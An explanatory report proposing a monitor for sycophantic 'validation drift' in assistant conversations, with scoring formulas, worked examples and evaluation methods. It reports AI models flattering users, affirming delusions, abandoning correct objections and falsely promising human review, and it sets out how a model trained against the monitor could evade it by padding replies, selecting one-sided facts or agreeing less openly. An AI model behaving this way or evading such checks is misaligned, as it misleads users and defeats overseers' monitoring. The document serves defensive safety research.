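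One item on their questionnaire comes close to describing a conversation with no information gain. It is about friends who keep discussing a problem "even after we both know all of the details about what happened", and the alarm would catch that habit. Another item is about friends who talk about "all of the different bad things that might happen". The alarm would miss this habit in a conversation with an assistant, because each new disaster the assistant helped the user imagine would count as new content.

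Co-rumination seems to worsen mood particularly when nobody tries to move on to a distraction or a solution, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. This supports checking whether an assistant ever tries to move the conversation on. But Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 adolescents and found that co-rumination with online friends weakened the link between social anxiety and later depression among the more socially anxious. Even repetitive talk may be better than none for someone who finds it hard to talk to people face to face.

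Excessive reassurance seeking is a related problem. Someone asks whether a headache could be a tumour, feels better when told it almost certainly isn't, then doubts the answer and asks again. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* describes how the relief makes the person more likely to ask next time. According to *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, the habit may work much like compulsive checking in both conditions, though sufferers and their families often see it as support.

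Repeatedly seeking reassurance from friends and family can strain those relationships. According to a theory of depression described in *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend*, people offer support at first but become agitated by repeated demands and eventually reject the person. Evraire, Dozois and Wilde (2022), in *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust*, studied 110 couples and found that reassurance seeking predicted lower trust the next day only for some people, such as women with an anxious attachment style. A chatbot will keep answering without becoming agitated, which spares the user a rejection but also removes one of the things that might have made her stop.

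An alarm should flag the twentieth reassurance, even if it is accurate, kind and almost identical to a first reply that helped the user.

### Being told you are right

The best evidence of harm from an assistant's affirmation concerns people's actions rather than their feelings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The table shows how much higher or lower their answers were on a seven-point scale after an endorsing reply or chat.

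| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. In the first and third experiments, participants trusted the endorsing AI 6 to 9 per cent more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13 per cent higher.

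A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that the harm comes from endorsing what someone did rather than from sounding kind, which is encouraging for anyone trying to avoid false alarms in the widower's case.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the criticism may have caused part of the difference. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirming with neutral AI in a test with 1,099 people. One conversation with the affirming version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to affirmation, although blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise.

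In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants hold 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no AI, and there were 1,364 participants in total. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the affirming AI than among users of the neutral one. Users of the affirming AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

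These effects are small, and they are hard to apply to grief because the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But the results suggest a harm that no alarm limited to one conversation could detect. Each chat might be harmless by itself, but the habit might make friends seem like harder work. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the affirming AI expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand. Users may not welcome a remedy. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the affirming one.

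### Other good conversations

Several other kinds of conversation combine little new content with a lot of agreement.

| Conversation | Why little is new | Why the assistant agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Practising vocabulary | The learner wants the same words again | Most of the answers are right |
| Confirming a plan | The user has already worked it out | The plan is correct |
| Summarising | The content comes from earlier turns | The points are the user's own |
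| Role play | The story is already established | The character is a loyal servant |
| Finishing a task | Nothing remains to be done | The user is pleased with the result |

In most of these conversations, the user's request explains the low score, so software could check for such a request before flagging a conversation. But some requests shouldn't prevent a flag. If the homeowner asked for a summary of all the reasons to think she had rising damp, she would be asking the assistant to repeat her own view back to her. A user can also stop treating a role play as fiction without saying so, and then the original request is no longer a good reason to ignore the low score.

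### Telling support from drift

Checking whether the assistant is agreeing with a feeling or with a factual claim would exempt most of the widower's conversation and still flag the homeowner's, but it can miss claims that people express as feelings. Suppose the widower writes, "I feel so abandoned by my daughter," and the assistant answers, "Anyone would be hurt if their daughter had abandoned them." The reply validates his hurt, but it also accepts that she has abandoned him, when she may phone every Sunday and get no answer.

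Agreement can also be hard to recognise. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's claim but approves of what the user did. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* uses this exchange to show why counting agreement with explicit claims isn't enough. Personal questions also often have no established answer to check a reply against.

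Another option is to suspend the alarm unless the user has asked for advice, since a friend in distress sometimes wants suggestions and sometimes only wants someone to listen (Reynolds, 2020, *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings*). This rule would miss some harmful replies. For example, the widower might mention in passing, without asking for advice, that his brother-in-law has offered cash for the house if he signs by Friday, and that he is going to accept. The alarm would stay silent even if the assistant called this a brave step and so endorsed a plan that he may regret for years.

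Asking for advice isn't a reliable sign that the alarm should stay on, either. The person with the headache asks a direct question each time, and an accurate answer will stay much the same. Someone else might write, "My sister is jealous of me. What should I do?" Five practical suggestions would answer her question and add plenty of new content without questioning whether her sister is jealous.

A monitor could instead track the user's state, treating rising certainty as a sign of drift and falling distress as a sign of support. Neither rule works for the house sale, because the widower may grow calmer as he becomes surer that he should sign. Falling distress is also misleading when a user seeks reassurance repeatedly, since each answer brings relief and makes the next question more likely. Distress can also rise in a helpful conversation, such as when the widower first describes the night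 his wife died.

Certainty is also a flawed measure. It should rise when an assistant confirms a correct plan. In the three-week experiment, it was no higher with the affirming AI than with the neutral one, even though people became relatively more inclined to take their problems to the affirming AI. Feeling understood, rather than greater certainty, accounted for much of that shift.

Text is also a poor guide to whether someone feels better. In the crisis conversations that Althoff and colleagues studied, people's language became more positive at the very end whether or not they later said they felt better. The researchers attribute this to politeness, since people thank a counsellor for listening even when they feel no better.

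## Combining new content and agreement into one alarm

An alarm needs a rule for deciding when low scores have lasted long enough to matter. The two published rules described here detect stalled conversations without using agreement, but parts of them can be reused.

### Rules for spotting a stall

Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026), in *Dialogue Telemetry*, designed two scores for a machine that interviews witnesses about a missing hiker. The machine works through eight categories, including the hiker's last known location, medical needs and companions. The Progress Estimator rates how much the machine could still learn about each category:

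progress left = [α × ρ × H(v) + (1 − α) × ψ] × w × g

Here v is how complete the category is, from 0 to 1, and H(v) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability v. The chance ρ that another question will help is (k + 1)/(m + 2), where k of the m questions so far produced something new. ψ is high when the witness has said little about the category compared with the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The weight w reflects importance (0.9 for location, 0.5 for the weather), and g holds back categories that depend on others.

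If one of three questions about location has helped and the category is half complete, ρ is 0.4 and H(v) is 1 bit, so the expected gain from another question is 0.4 bits. H(v) is zero both when a category is complete and when it is empty, so only ψ gives an empty category a high score.

The Stalling Index rises when the machine keeps asking about one category and learns little. When a single category is repeating, the formula is

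stalling = [β × (r − 1)/3 + (1 − β) × (1 + s)/2] × (1 − 5Δv)

where r is how many of the last three questions concerned that category, s is the cosine similarity between the category's embedding before and after the latest answer, and Δv is how much that answer added to completeness. A gain of 0.2 or more sets the index to zero. Suppose two of the last three questions were about location, the similarity is 0.9 and the second answer added 0.02. With β at 0.5, the index is 0.58 before some final rescaling, well above the alarm threshold of 0.2.

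The index depends mainly on Δv, which came from people's ratings of the answers, and the similarity term has less effect than it seems to. A category's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of all the answers about it, so a second answer whose embedding is at right angles to the first still gives a similarity of 0.71. This makes (1 + s)/2 equal to 0.85, compared with 1 for an exact repeat.

In two simulated 20-turn interviews, the index detected both stalls that the researchers had written into one interview and raised no false alarm in the other. But they defined a stall as a run of questions about one category that each added no more than 0.05 to completeness. The index uses almost the same rule, so a good result was close to guaranteed.

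*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracks what a simulated user has learned. It breaks an answer down into the ideas a person needs to understand it. For each idea, the user is at one of four levels: unaware, struggling, partly familiar or fully familiar. After each reply, a language model judges how well the assistant explained each idea, and fixed rules decide whether the user moves up a level.

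The conversation ends in success when the user knows at least 80 per cent of the ideas well. From turn 5 onwards, it also ends if the last five turns meet at least two of these three conditions: the user was overloaded in at least four of those turns, no idea moved up a level, and the assistant mentioned none of the ideas.

Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with 705 sessions in which people discussed maths problems or specialist questions with an assistant. When people's results clearly differed between two assistants or teaching strategies, the simulator's results differed in the same direction 73 to 74 per cent of the time. That supports using the simulator to rank assistants, but it doesn't show that five turns is the right window for detecting a stall. A live monitor also has no access to a real user's knowledge, and the simulated user never forgets or becomes more confused.

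The rule could also miss a run of replies that only confirm what the user said. Such a reply rightly can't count as a good explanation, but it still mentions the idea, so the third condition fails and the conversation continues unless the user is overloaded.

### The design

The alarm described here is a construction from parts of the published methods. Nobody has tested the combination, and its settings are only illustrative.

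The software splits each reply into claims, as Chen, Lau and Frermann do, and checks them against a record of everything both parties have said, including the message the assistant is answering. A claim is new if nothing in the record entails it. Repeating a claim with more certainty earns no credit. The new content of reply t is

Nₜ = total relevance of the new claims ÷ number of claims in the reply

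A language model rates each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the question the user set out to answer, not just to her latest message. If the reply makes no claims, Nₜ is zero.

If the record includes the user's messages, a reply that just repeats the homeowner's diagnosis scores zero. The same change helps the embedding measure, but less. If the software adds her message at full weight before scoring the reply, the echo "Yes, it's definitely rising damp" falls from 0.78 nats to 0.36, while the objection about the overflowing gutter falls from 0.55 to 0.48, so the objection now scores higher, as it should. An operator could use embeddings as a fast first check, then count claims in the conversations that look suspicious.

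Some flattery would still score above zero. Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased a user's idea and extrapolated from it to claim it had grand implications. The rephrasing would score zero, but the implications would be new claims, and a lenient judge might consider them relevant.

Dividing by the number of claims corrects for length. A short reply such as "It's the gutter" can score 1, the same as a list of eight new causes, and 200 words of agreement score no higher than one sentence of it. But a reply that recaps four earlier points before adding an excellent fifth scores only 0.2.

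Counting claims also makes the score less sensitive to style. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, a research assistant read a ChatGPT-5 conversation whose "fancy language" seemed to reinforce a delusion. On a closer reading, "the content itself was the same thing over and over again".

The agreement score covers only the user's conclusions and plans:

Aₜ = conclusions and plans the reply accepts ÷ conclusions and plans in the user's message

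If the user's message contains no conclusions, the agreement score is zero. The judge ignores sympathy and thanks, but counts building on a plan without questioning it as acceptance. A message like the widower's about his wife's coat contains no conclusion to accept, so a kind reply doesn't raise the score. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina and Nihalani, 2026) provides some support for this separation. Chatbots' unsafe responses to users with delusions were associated with how many of the user's premises the chatbot had accepted, not with how much emotional validation it had given.

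Single replies are too erratic to act on. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study of seven models in which some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. The software therefore averages each new score with the previous smoothed one:

N̄ₜ = ½Nₜ + ½N̄ₜ₋₁ and Āₜ = ½Aₜ + ½Āₜ₋₁

Both smoothed series start from the averages of the first three replies. Those averages are also the reference levels, n₀ for new content and a₀ for agreement, unless new content starts below 0.5 or agreement starts above 0.5. In those cases, the software uses 0.5 as the reference, because the alarm would otherwise miss conversations that were sycophantic from the start.

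The joint change is the smaller of the fall in new content and the rise in agreement:

Dₜ = min(n₀ − N̄ₜ, Āₜ − a₀)

A cumulative-sum rule, a method that factories use to detect small but lasting faults, then adds up the changes:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Dₜ − 0.25)

The sum starts at zero after the third reply, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds 1. Subtracting 0.25 each time stops small fluctuations from building up. A conversation made up entirely of echoes would set off the alarm at turn 8. Averaging over the whole conversation would be simpler but would hide the order of events. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that conversations with nearly the same average level of a behaviour could differ greatly in how that behaviour developed from turn to turn.

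Operators would have to revise the settings for each new model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models. Six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared by September 2026. Models no longer tended to abandon correct answers when challenged, but they had become more likely to match their praise to the user's preferences. Agreement also doesn't always rise during a conversation. 404 Media reports that, in a test of five models with a user who showed signs of delusion, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on.

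### A conversation about quitting a job

In this invented example, a man with four months of savings wants to leave his insurance company job and open a bicycle repair shop. Each reply contains four claims, and every new claim is fully relevant.

| Turn | Reply | New content (smoothed) | Agreement (smoothed) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists four things to check before resigning | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |
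| 2 | Doubts that four months' savings will be enough | 0.75 | 0.00 | – |
| 3 | Suggests asking for part-time hours, though he expects a refusal | 0.50 | 0.00 | – |
| 4 | Agrees he would regret staying, but questions how many customers he would have | 0.50 (0.63) | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.00 |
| 5 | Agrees that his friends will spread the word, and suggests a cycling club | 0.50 (0.56) | 1.00 (0.63) | 0.00 |
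| 6 | Calls Friday a good day to resign, and mentions giving notice in writing | 0.25 (0.41) | 1.00 (0.81) | 0.09 |
| 7 | Agrees that four months' savings will be enough after all | 0.00 (0.20) | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.39 |
| 8 | Agrees that his manager never valued him | 0.00 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.95) | 0.79 |
| 9 | Agrees that he is ready | 0.00 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.98) | **1.24** |
| 10 | Agrees that his resignation letter is perfect | 0.00 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.99) | 1.71 |

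The first three replies average 0.75 for new content and zero for agreement. By turn 7, smoothed new content has fallen by 0.55 and smoothed agreement has risen by 0.91. Subtracting 0.25 from the smaller change, 0.55, leaves 0.30 to add to the sum. The alarm goes off at turn 9.

At turn 7, the assistant also drops its objection from turn 2, although the man has given no new evidence. This reversal would count as new content in a record of the assistant's claims alone, but it doesn't in the combined record, because the man has just said the same thing.

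Suppose the assistant answers him at turn 7 with four facts about a repair shop in the next town. It opened two years ago, covered its costs within four months, has a three-week waiting list and has just hired a second mechanic. All four are true, new and relevant, and they support his view that his savings will last. The assistant leaves out two other shops nearby that closed within a year.

The reply scores 1 for new content and 1 for agreement. The sum drops to zero at turn 7, then rises to 0.15, 0.47 and 0.88 as the echoes resume. The alarm does not go off during the ten turns, although the man may now be more confident than the echoes would have made him.

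One selective reply only delays the alarm, since another echo at turn 11 would set it off. But the sum can't grow while smoothed new content stays at 0.5 or above, so if half the claims in every reply were new, the assistant could support his plan indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

### Both signals or either one

The joint change is the smaller of the two changes, so the combined alarm can never go off before an alarm that uses the same settings on just one of them, and it can't catch a conversation that either single alarm would miss. Its only advantage is fewer false alarms.

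The table adds two more invented conversations with the same first three scores. In one, the user keeps repeating a false claim and the assistant keeps giving the same correction. In the other, the user reaches sound conclusions, and the assistant agrees while adding useful details, so three of every four claims are new.

| Conversation | New content alone | Agreement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
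| Quitting a job, with echoes | Turn 9 | Turn 7 | Turn 9 |
| Quitting a job, with one selective reply | Silent | Turn 7 | Silent |
| Assistant repeats a correction | Turn 7 | Silent | Silent |
| User reasons well and learns more | Silent | Turn 6 | Silent |

An alarm based on new content alone would penalise assistants for holding firm. In the study that Hedrih describes, models affirmed a repeated false statement in 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of their responses. The best of them therefore rejected it almost every time, and a model that does this has little new to say after the first few rejections.

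An alarm based on agreement alone does better in both versions of the conversation about quitting. It goes off two turns earlier, and the selective reply doesn't silence it. But it also flags the user who is reasoning well.

The better rule therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only prompts a second model to check the user's conclusions in the background, agreement alone may be enough, since a false alarm wastes little more than computing time. Requiring both signals makes more sense when an alarm would interrupt the user.

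### Training a model against the alarm

If a developer penalised a model during training whenever the alarm went off, the model could learn, instead of informing users, to avoid the alarm. The easiest way to avoid it would be to pad replies with trivia.

Suppose the assistant answers the man with the usual four echoes, then adds four facts, such as that bicycle chains have a standard width and that spring is the busiest season for repairs. If the judge considers all four facts relevant, half of the eight claims are new and the reply scores 0.5. The sum stops growing, even though the assistant still endorses everything he says. The length correction makes padding less efficient but can't prevent it.

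A strict relevance judge is a better defence. If it rated each piece of trivia at 0.5, a reply with four echoes would score below 0.5 however much trivia the model added. But the model could then switch to relevant, one-sided facts, which may be worse for the user than trivia. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of claims, so training a model against the alarm might make its flattery less repetitive but more convincing.

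A model could also avoid the alarm by agreeing less openly. It might replace "You're right to resign" with "I can hear how much this matters to you", which doesn't endorse resigning but could encourage him just as much.

Panagopoulos and colleagues found another problem when they trained simulated interviewers with a penalty for a high Stalling Index. When the interview could continue after a stall, interviewers with the penalty completed 6.6 of the eight categories on average, while those that could see the index but received no penalty completed all eight. The researchers think the penalty made the interviewers too cautious. When a stall ended the interview, the penalty helped, raising the number of completed categories from 2.4 to 7.2. But an assistant that repeats itself to help a confused user is in the first situation, where the penalty did harm.

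New content can be wasted on the user. Of the nine models that Lee and colleagues compared, DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most, but it also overloaded them more than all but one of the others, which they call "knowledge-dumping". Across all nine models, 65 per cent of the ideas explained to novices were wasted because the novice lacked the background or was already overloaded. A model that had learned to keep new content high could easily overload users in the same way.

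Developers would do better to use the alarm only for monitoring, not as part of the training reward. They would also need to watch for longer replies and more marginal facts, because ordinary training on users' approval may favour both.

### What the alarm should trigger

Telling the assistant to be more honest may help only briefly. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) simulated conversations with users who made delusional claims. Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or had it assess itself partway through. Each of these produced explicit pushback, but the model was affirming the claims again within a few turns of the user returning to them.

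The models could criticise the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that the models' earlier validating replies outweighed the brief correction. This would fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's endorsements have a lasting effect on its later messages. But the explanation is untested, and most of the interventions involved only one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

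These results suggest having a fresh copy of the model check the claim without seeing the conversation. When the alarm goes off at turn 9, the software could ask this copy whether four months' savings is enough to open a repair shop. It could then put the answer into the assistant's instructions for every later turn, so that the correction doesn't end up far back in the conversation history. It should also reset the sum to zero and keep monitoring, because a second alarm would show that the correction had failed.

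*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, found that a simple instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures in seven of eight model variants. The researchers think elaborate procedures give a model more room to rationalise its agreement.

Simple instructions may not be enough for users with delusions. Aquilina and Nihalani found that telling models to assess the user's distress backfired when the user's messages had a delusional framing. Only prompts that addressed delusions directly and explained how to respond closed the safety gap. Those prompts relied on a delusion classifier that was unreliable on the models that needed it most.

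Corrections may last longer in people than in chatbots. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Participants also rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. A user's complaint that the assistant was more helpful before the alarm went off is therefore weak evidence of a false alarm.

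Sometimes the assistant only needs to admit that it has nothing to add. One of Lee and colleagues' prompts tells it to do this and offer a new direction, such as a related topic or a specific case. This response would do little harm if the alarm were false, unlike arguing against the user's view.

For questions about the world, the best new direction is usually evidence from outside the conversation. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that a stalled interviewer could turn to maps, photographs or sensors. The assistant could likewise ask the man to get a quote for rent and count the repairs he did last month. Those figures could change his mind or give him a good reason to go ahead, and the assistant can't select them to please him.

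If there are signs of delusion or danger, the operator shouldn't leave the response to the model. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran eight models through simulated conversations in which delusions developed over 12 turns. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Stanford (2026) reports that the researchers who studied the delusional chat logs want clear rules for escalating a conversation when a user shows tendencies toward self-harm or violence. They also suggest filters that flag harmful use, though they acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

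Escalation also requires someone to receive the report. In the Brooks transcripts that Adler analysed, ChatGPT's promises of human review were false. An assistant should offer a handover only if the operator has staff to take it, and the software should confirm that the report has arrived before the assistant tells the user it has.

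## How to test whether the alarm works

To test the alarm, developers need an independent record of which conversations had drifted, and no such record exists. They could build one from people's labels, users' ratings, tests of what users know or believe, or what happens to users later. These standards can give different results for the same conversation. For example, a homeowner who ends up convinced that she has rising damp, when the gutter is to blame, might rate the conversation highly but fail a test of what she knows.

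| Standard | What it might record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two of three readers think the assistant stopped informing her | Readers disagree, and none of them can see the gutter |
| Users' votes | A thumbs-up | She liked hearing that she was right |
| Belief accuracy | Her confidence in the wrong cause rose from 25 to 97 per cent | Someone must know the true cause and question her beforehand |
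| Later outcome | The wall is still damp after she has paid for a chemical barrier | It takes months, and she may never report it |

Belief accuracy is the closest measure of whether the alarm serves its purpose, because the harm is that users become more certain without becoming better informed. Labels are still needed to check whether the alarm detects the pattern it was built to detect, and belief accuracy can then be used to check whether that pattern matters.

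Lee and colleagues measured learning directly in the maths sessions they used to check their simulator. Participants took one test before the conversation and another after it:

learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

Someone whose test score rises from 4 to 7 out of 10 has learned half of what was left to learn. The sessions on specialist questions had no tests, so the researchers had only people's own ratings.

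Testing the alarm requires testing the user, because the transcript alone doesn't show how much the user learned. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden thing by asking yes-or-no questions. When the researchers gave several models the same finished set of questions and answers, stronger models named the hidden thing more reliably. People presumably also differ in how well they use the same information.

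Later outcomes matter most to users, but they are hard to collect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048 per cent of them, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

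A lack of complaints isn't evidence that a conversation went well. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79 per cent of the failures it identified, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

### Why users' ratings would mislead

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality. In ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than average. If developers tuned the alarm to go off in conversations that users disliked, it would miss many of the conversations it is meant to catch.

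Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the default version got no extra instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right one 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the default version and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic. But when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, they gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

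Developers couldn't solve this by treating high ratings as a warning, because neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the default one. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found replies warmest when they affirmed the user but still analysed the problem. In most conditions, more flattering replies seemed less warm. A poor rating might therefore mean that the assistant was honest but blunt, or that its flattery was too obvious.

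For the same reason, the match with preference votes that He and colleagues reported is weak evidence that their measure can detect drift.

### A blinded test of information gain

Information gain has passed one test against human judgement, though for questions rather than replies. In Twenty Questions, software can list the possible answers and calculate, before anyone answers a question, how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. If eight things are equally likely, a question that splits them four and four has an expected gain of 1 bit out of 3, or 33 per cent of the uncertainty. A question about one of the eight has an expected gain of 0.54 bits, or 18 per cent, because the answer will probably be no.

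Huang and colleagues chose 200 points in the games and showed a graduate-level annotator two possible next questions at each. The annotator didn't know the hidden thing, which model had written which question, or how either had scored. In 153 of the 200 pairs (76.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing), the annotator thought the higher-scoring question would narrow the possibilities better. When most confident, the annotator favoured the higher-scoring question 86.5 per cent of the time.

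The test was narrow. One annotator made all the choices, and the researchers left out pairs with almost equal scores, which would have been the hardest to judge. The annotator could also see the list of candidates, and nobody has such a list for a damp wall. Huang and colleagues say the result doesn't show that the score captures informativeness more broadly.

The alarm counts new claims in replies, so it would need its own version of this test. Developers could show people two replies to the same message, hide the scores, and ask which one adds more to what the user and the assistant have already said. Several people should judge each pair.

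### How far labellers agree

Potts and Sudhof had two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, label conversations for 63 features, including one for each half of the alarm. The models agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether a conversation had stalled and 99 per cent of the time on whether the assistant had validated the user. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47 and 0.43 respectively.

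Kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each applied the label at random, but at the same rate as in their real labelling. It is very high for a rare label, because labellers who almost never use it will nearly always agree that it doesn't apply. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

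The table uses the published figures to estimate what happened in every 1,000 cases, assuming that both models used each label equally often.

| | Conversation stalled | Assistant validated the user |
|---|---|---|
| Both models applied the label | 78 | 4 |
| Only one did | 130 | 10 |
| Neither did | 792 | 986 |
| Observed agreement | 87% | 99% |
| Chance agreement | 75.5% | 98.2% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.43 |

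Each model found about nine cases of validation in 1,000, but they agreed on only four. If developers used one model's labels as the truth, an alarm that copied the other model exactly would seem to miss more than half the cases.

The two labellers were also AI models, which may share mistakes that people wouldn't make. Agreement can improve without the labels becoming more accurate. Potts and Sudhof asked the models whether a conversation had failed and whether the user had noticed. Kappa was 0.62 when the models read the transcript and 0.84 when they read only a short summary of the labels that AI models had already given it, so both were working from the same summary, including any errors in it.

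People may not agree any better, given the low reliability of a single expert's ratings (0.184) in the survey by Ye and colleagues. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of n such experts:

reliability = 0.184n ÷ (1 + 0.184(n − 1))

Five experts would reach 0.53, and 18 would reach 0.8. Those experts rated short descriptions of behaviour, so fewer labellers might be enough if they had detailed instructions and real transcripts. A language model could do most of the labelling, as GPT-5 did for debates, but only after enough people had labelled a sample to check it against.

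### Whether the score measures drift

Labellers can also agree on the wrong thing. Research on sycophancy has a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Ye and colleagues describe two benchmarks that rank Gemini at opposite extremes. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, ranked it as the least. Both rankings could be right, because the benchmarks measure different behaviours under the name "sycophancy".

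Similarly, the two sycophantic versions in Naveed and Fain's study both validated the user in 94.3 per cent of replies to ELEPHANT's questions, so a detector of validating language couldn't have told them apart. But under pressure, the milder one ended with the right answer 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for the other. This supports basing the alarm's agreement score on the conclusions the assistant accepts.

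Valid scores should track other measures of the same things. The count of new claims should correlate with the embedding score and with people's judgements of what is new. The agreement score should be high when the assistant's reply is much more favourable to the user than the answer it gives without seeing her opinion.

The scores should also measure something other than a conversation's length, topic or warmth. Correlations aren't enough to test this, because longer conversations may really stop informing the user more often. Developers could instead edit conversations, changing one thing at a time, and check whether the scores change.

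| Edit | Correct effect on the alarm |
|---|---|
| Double the length of each reply without adding claims | None |
| Move the same exchange from damp walls to tax law | None |
| Make the replies warmer but keep every verdict | None |
| Replace justified objections with acceptance, at the same length and warmth | Goes off sooner |

Warmth is likely to be the main confound. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy and empathy are correlated, so an alarm could do well on labelled conversations just by detecting warmth. The method Isley and colleagues used to rewrite forum comments would be a good way to produce warmer replies for testing this.

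### When drift is rare

A valid and fairly accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of drifting conversations and flags 5 per cent of the others. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 conversations.

| | 10% drifting | 1% drifting | 0.076% drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting conversations | 10,000 | 1,000 | 76 |
| Correct alarms | 9,000 | 900 | 68 |
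| False alarms | 4,500 | 4,950 | 4,996 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% | 1.4% |

The alarm is equally good in all three columns. When only 1 per cent of conversations drift, false alarms outnumber correct ones because there are 99 good conversations for every drifting one. For at least half the alarms to be correct at that rate, the alarm could flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of good conversations.

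The rate in the last column is the share of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. Broader definitions give much higher rates. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. None of these rates measures validation drift, and nobody knows how common it is.

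These differences suggest running the alarm only where drift is common, such as in conversations about relationships. But people also look for comfort in those conversations, so the false positive rate would probably be higher there too.

The rate also changes with the model. Potts and Sudhof's labellers marked 8.3 per cent of 2,000 old ChatGPT exchanges as stalled. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same prompts, the figure was 0.4 per cent. A base rate from 2024 is therefore unreliable for 2026, though these were single exchanges and don't show how often long conversations stall now.

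It would help to have a second judge, with the same error rates, review every flagged conversation. In the middle column, this would leave 810 correct alarms and about 248 false ones, so 77 per cent would be right. This assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes, but both may well mistake the same reply to the widower for flattery.

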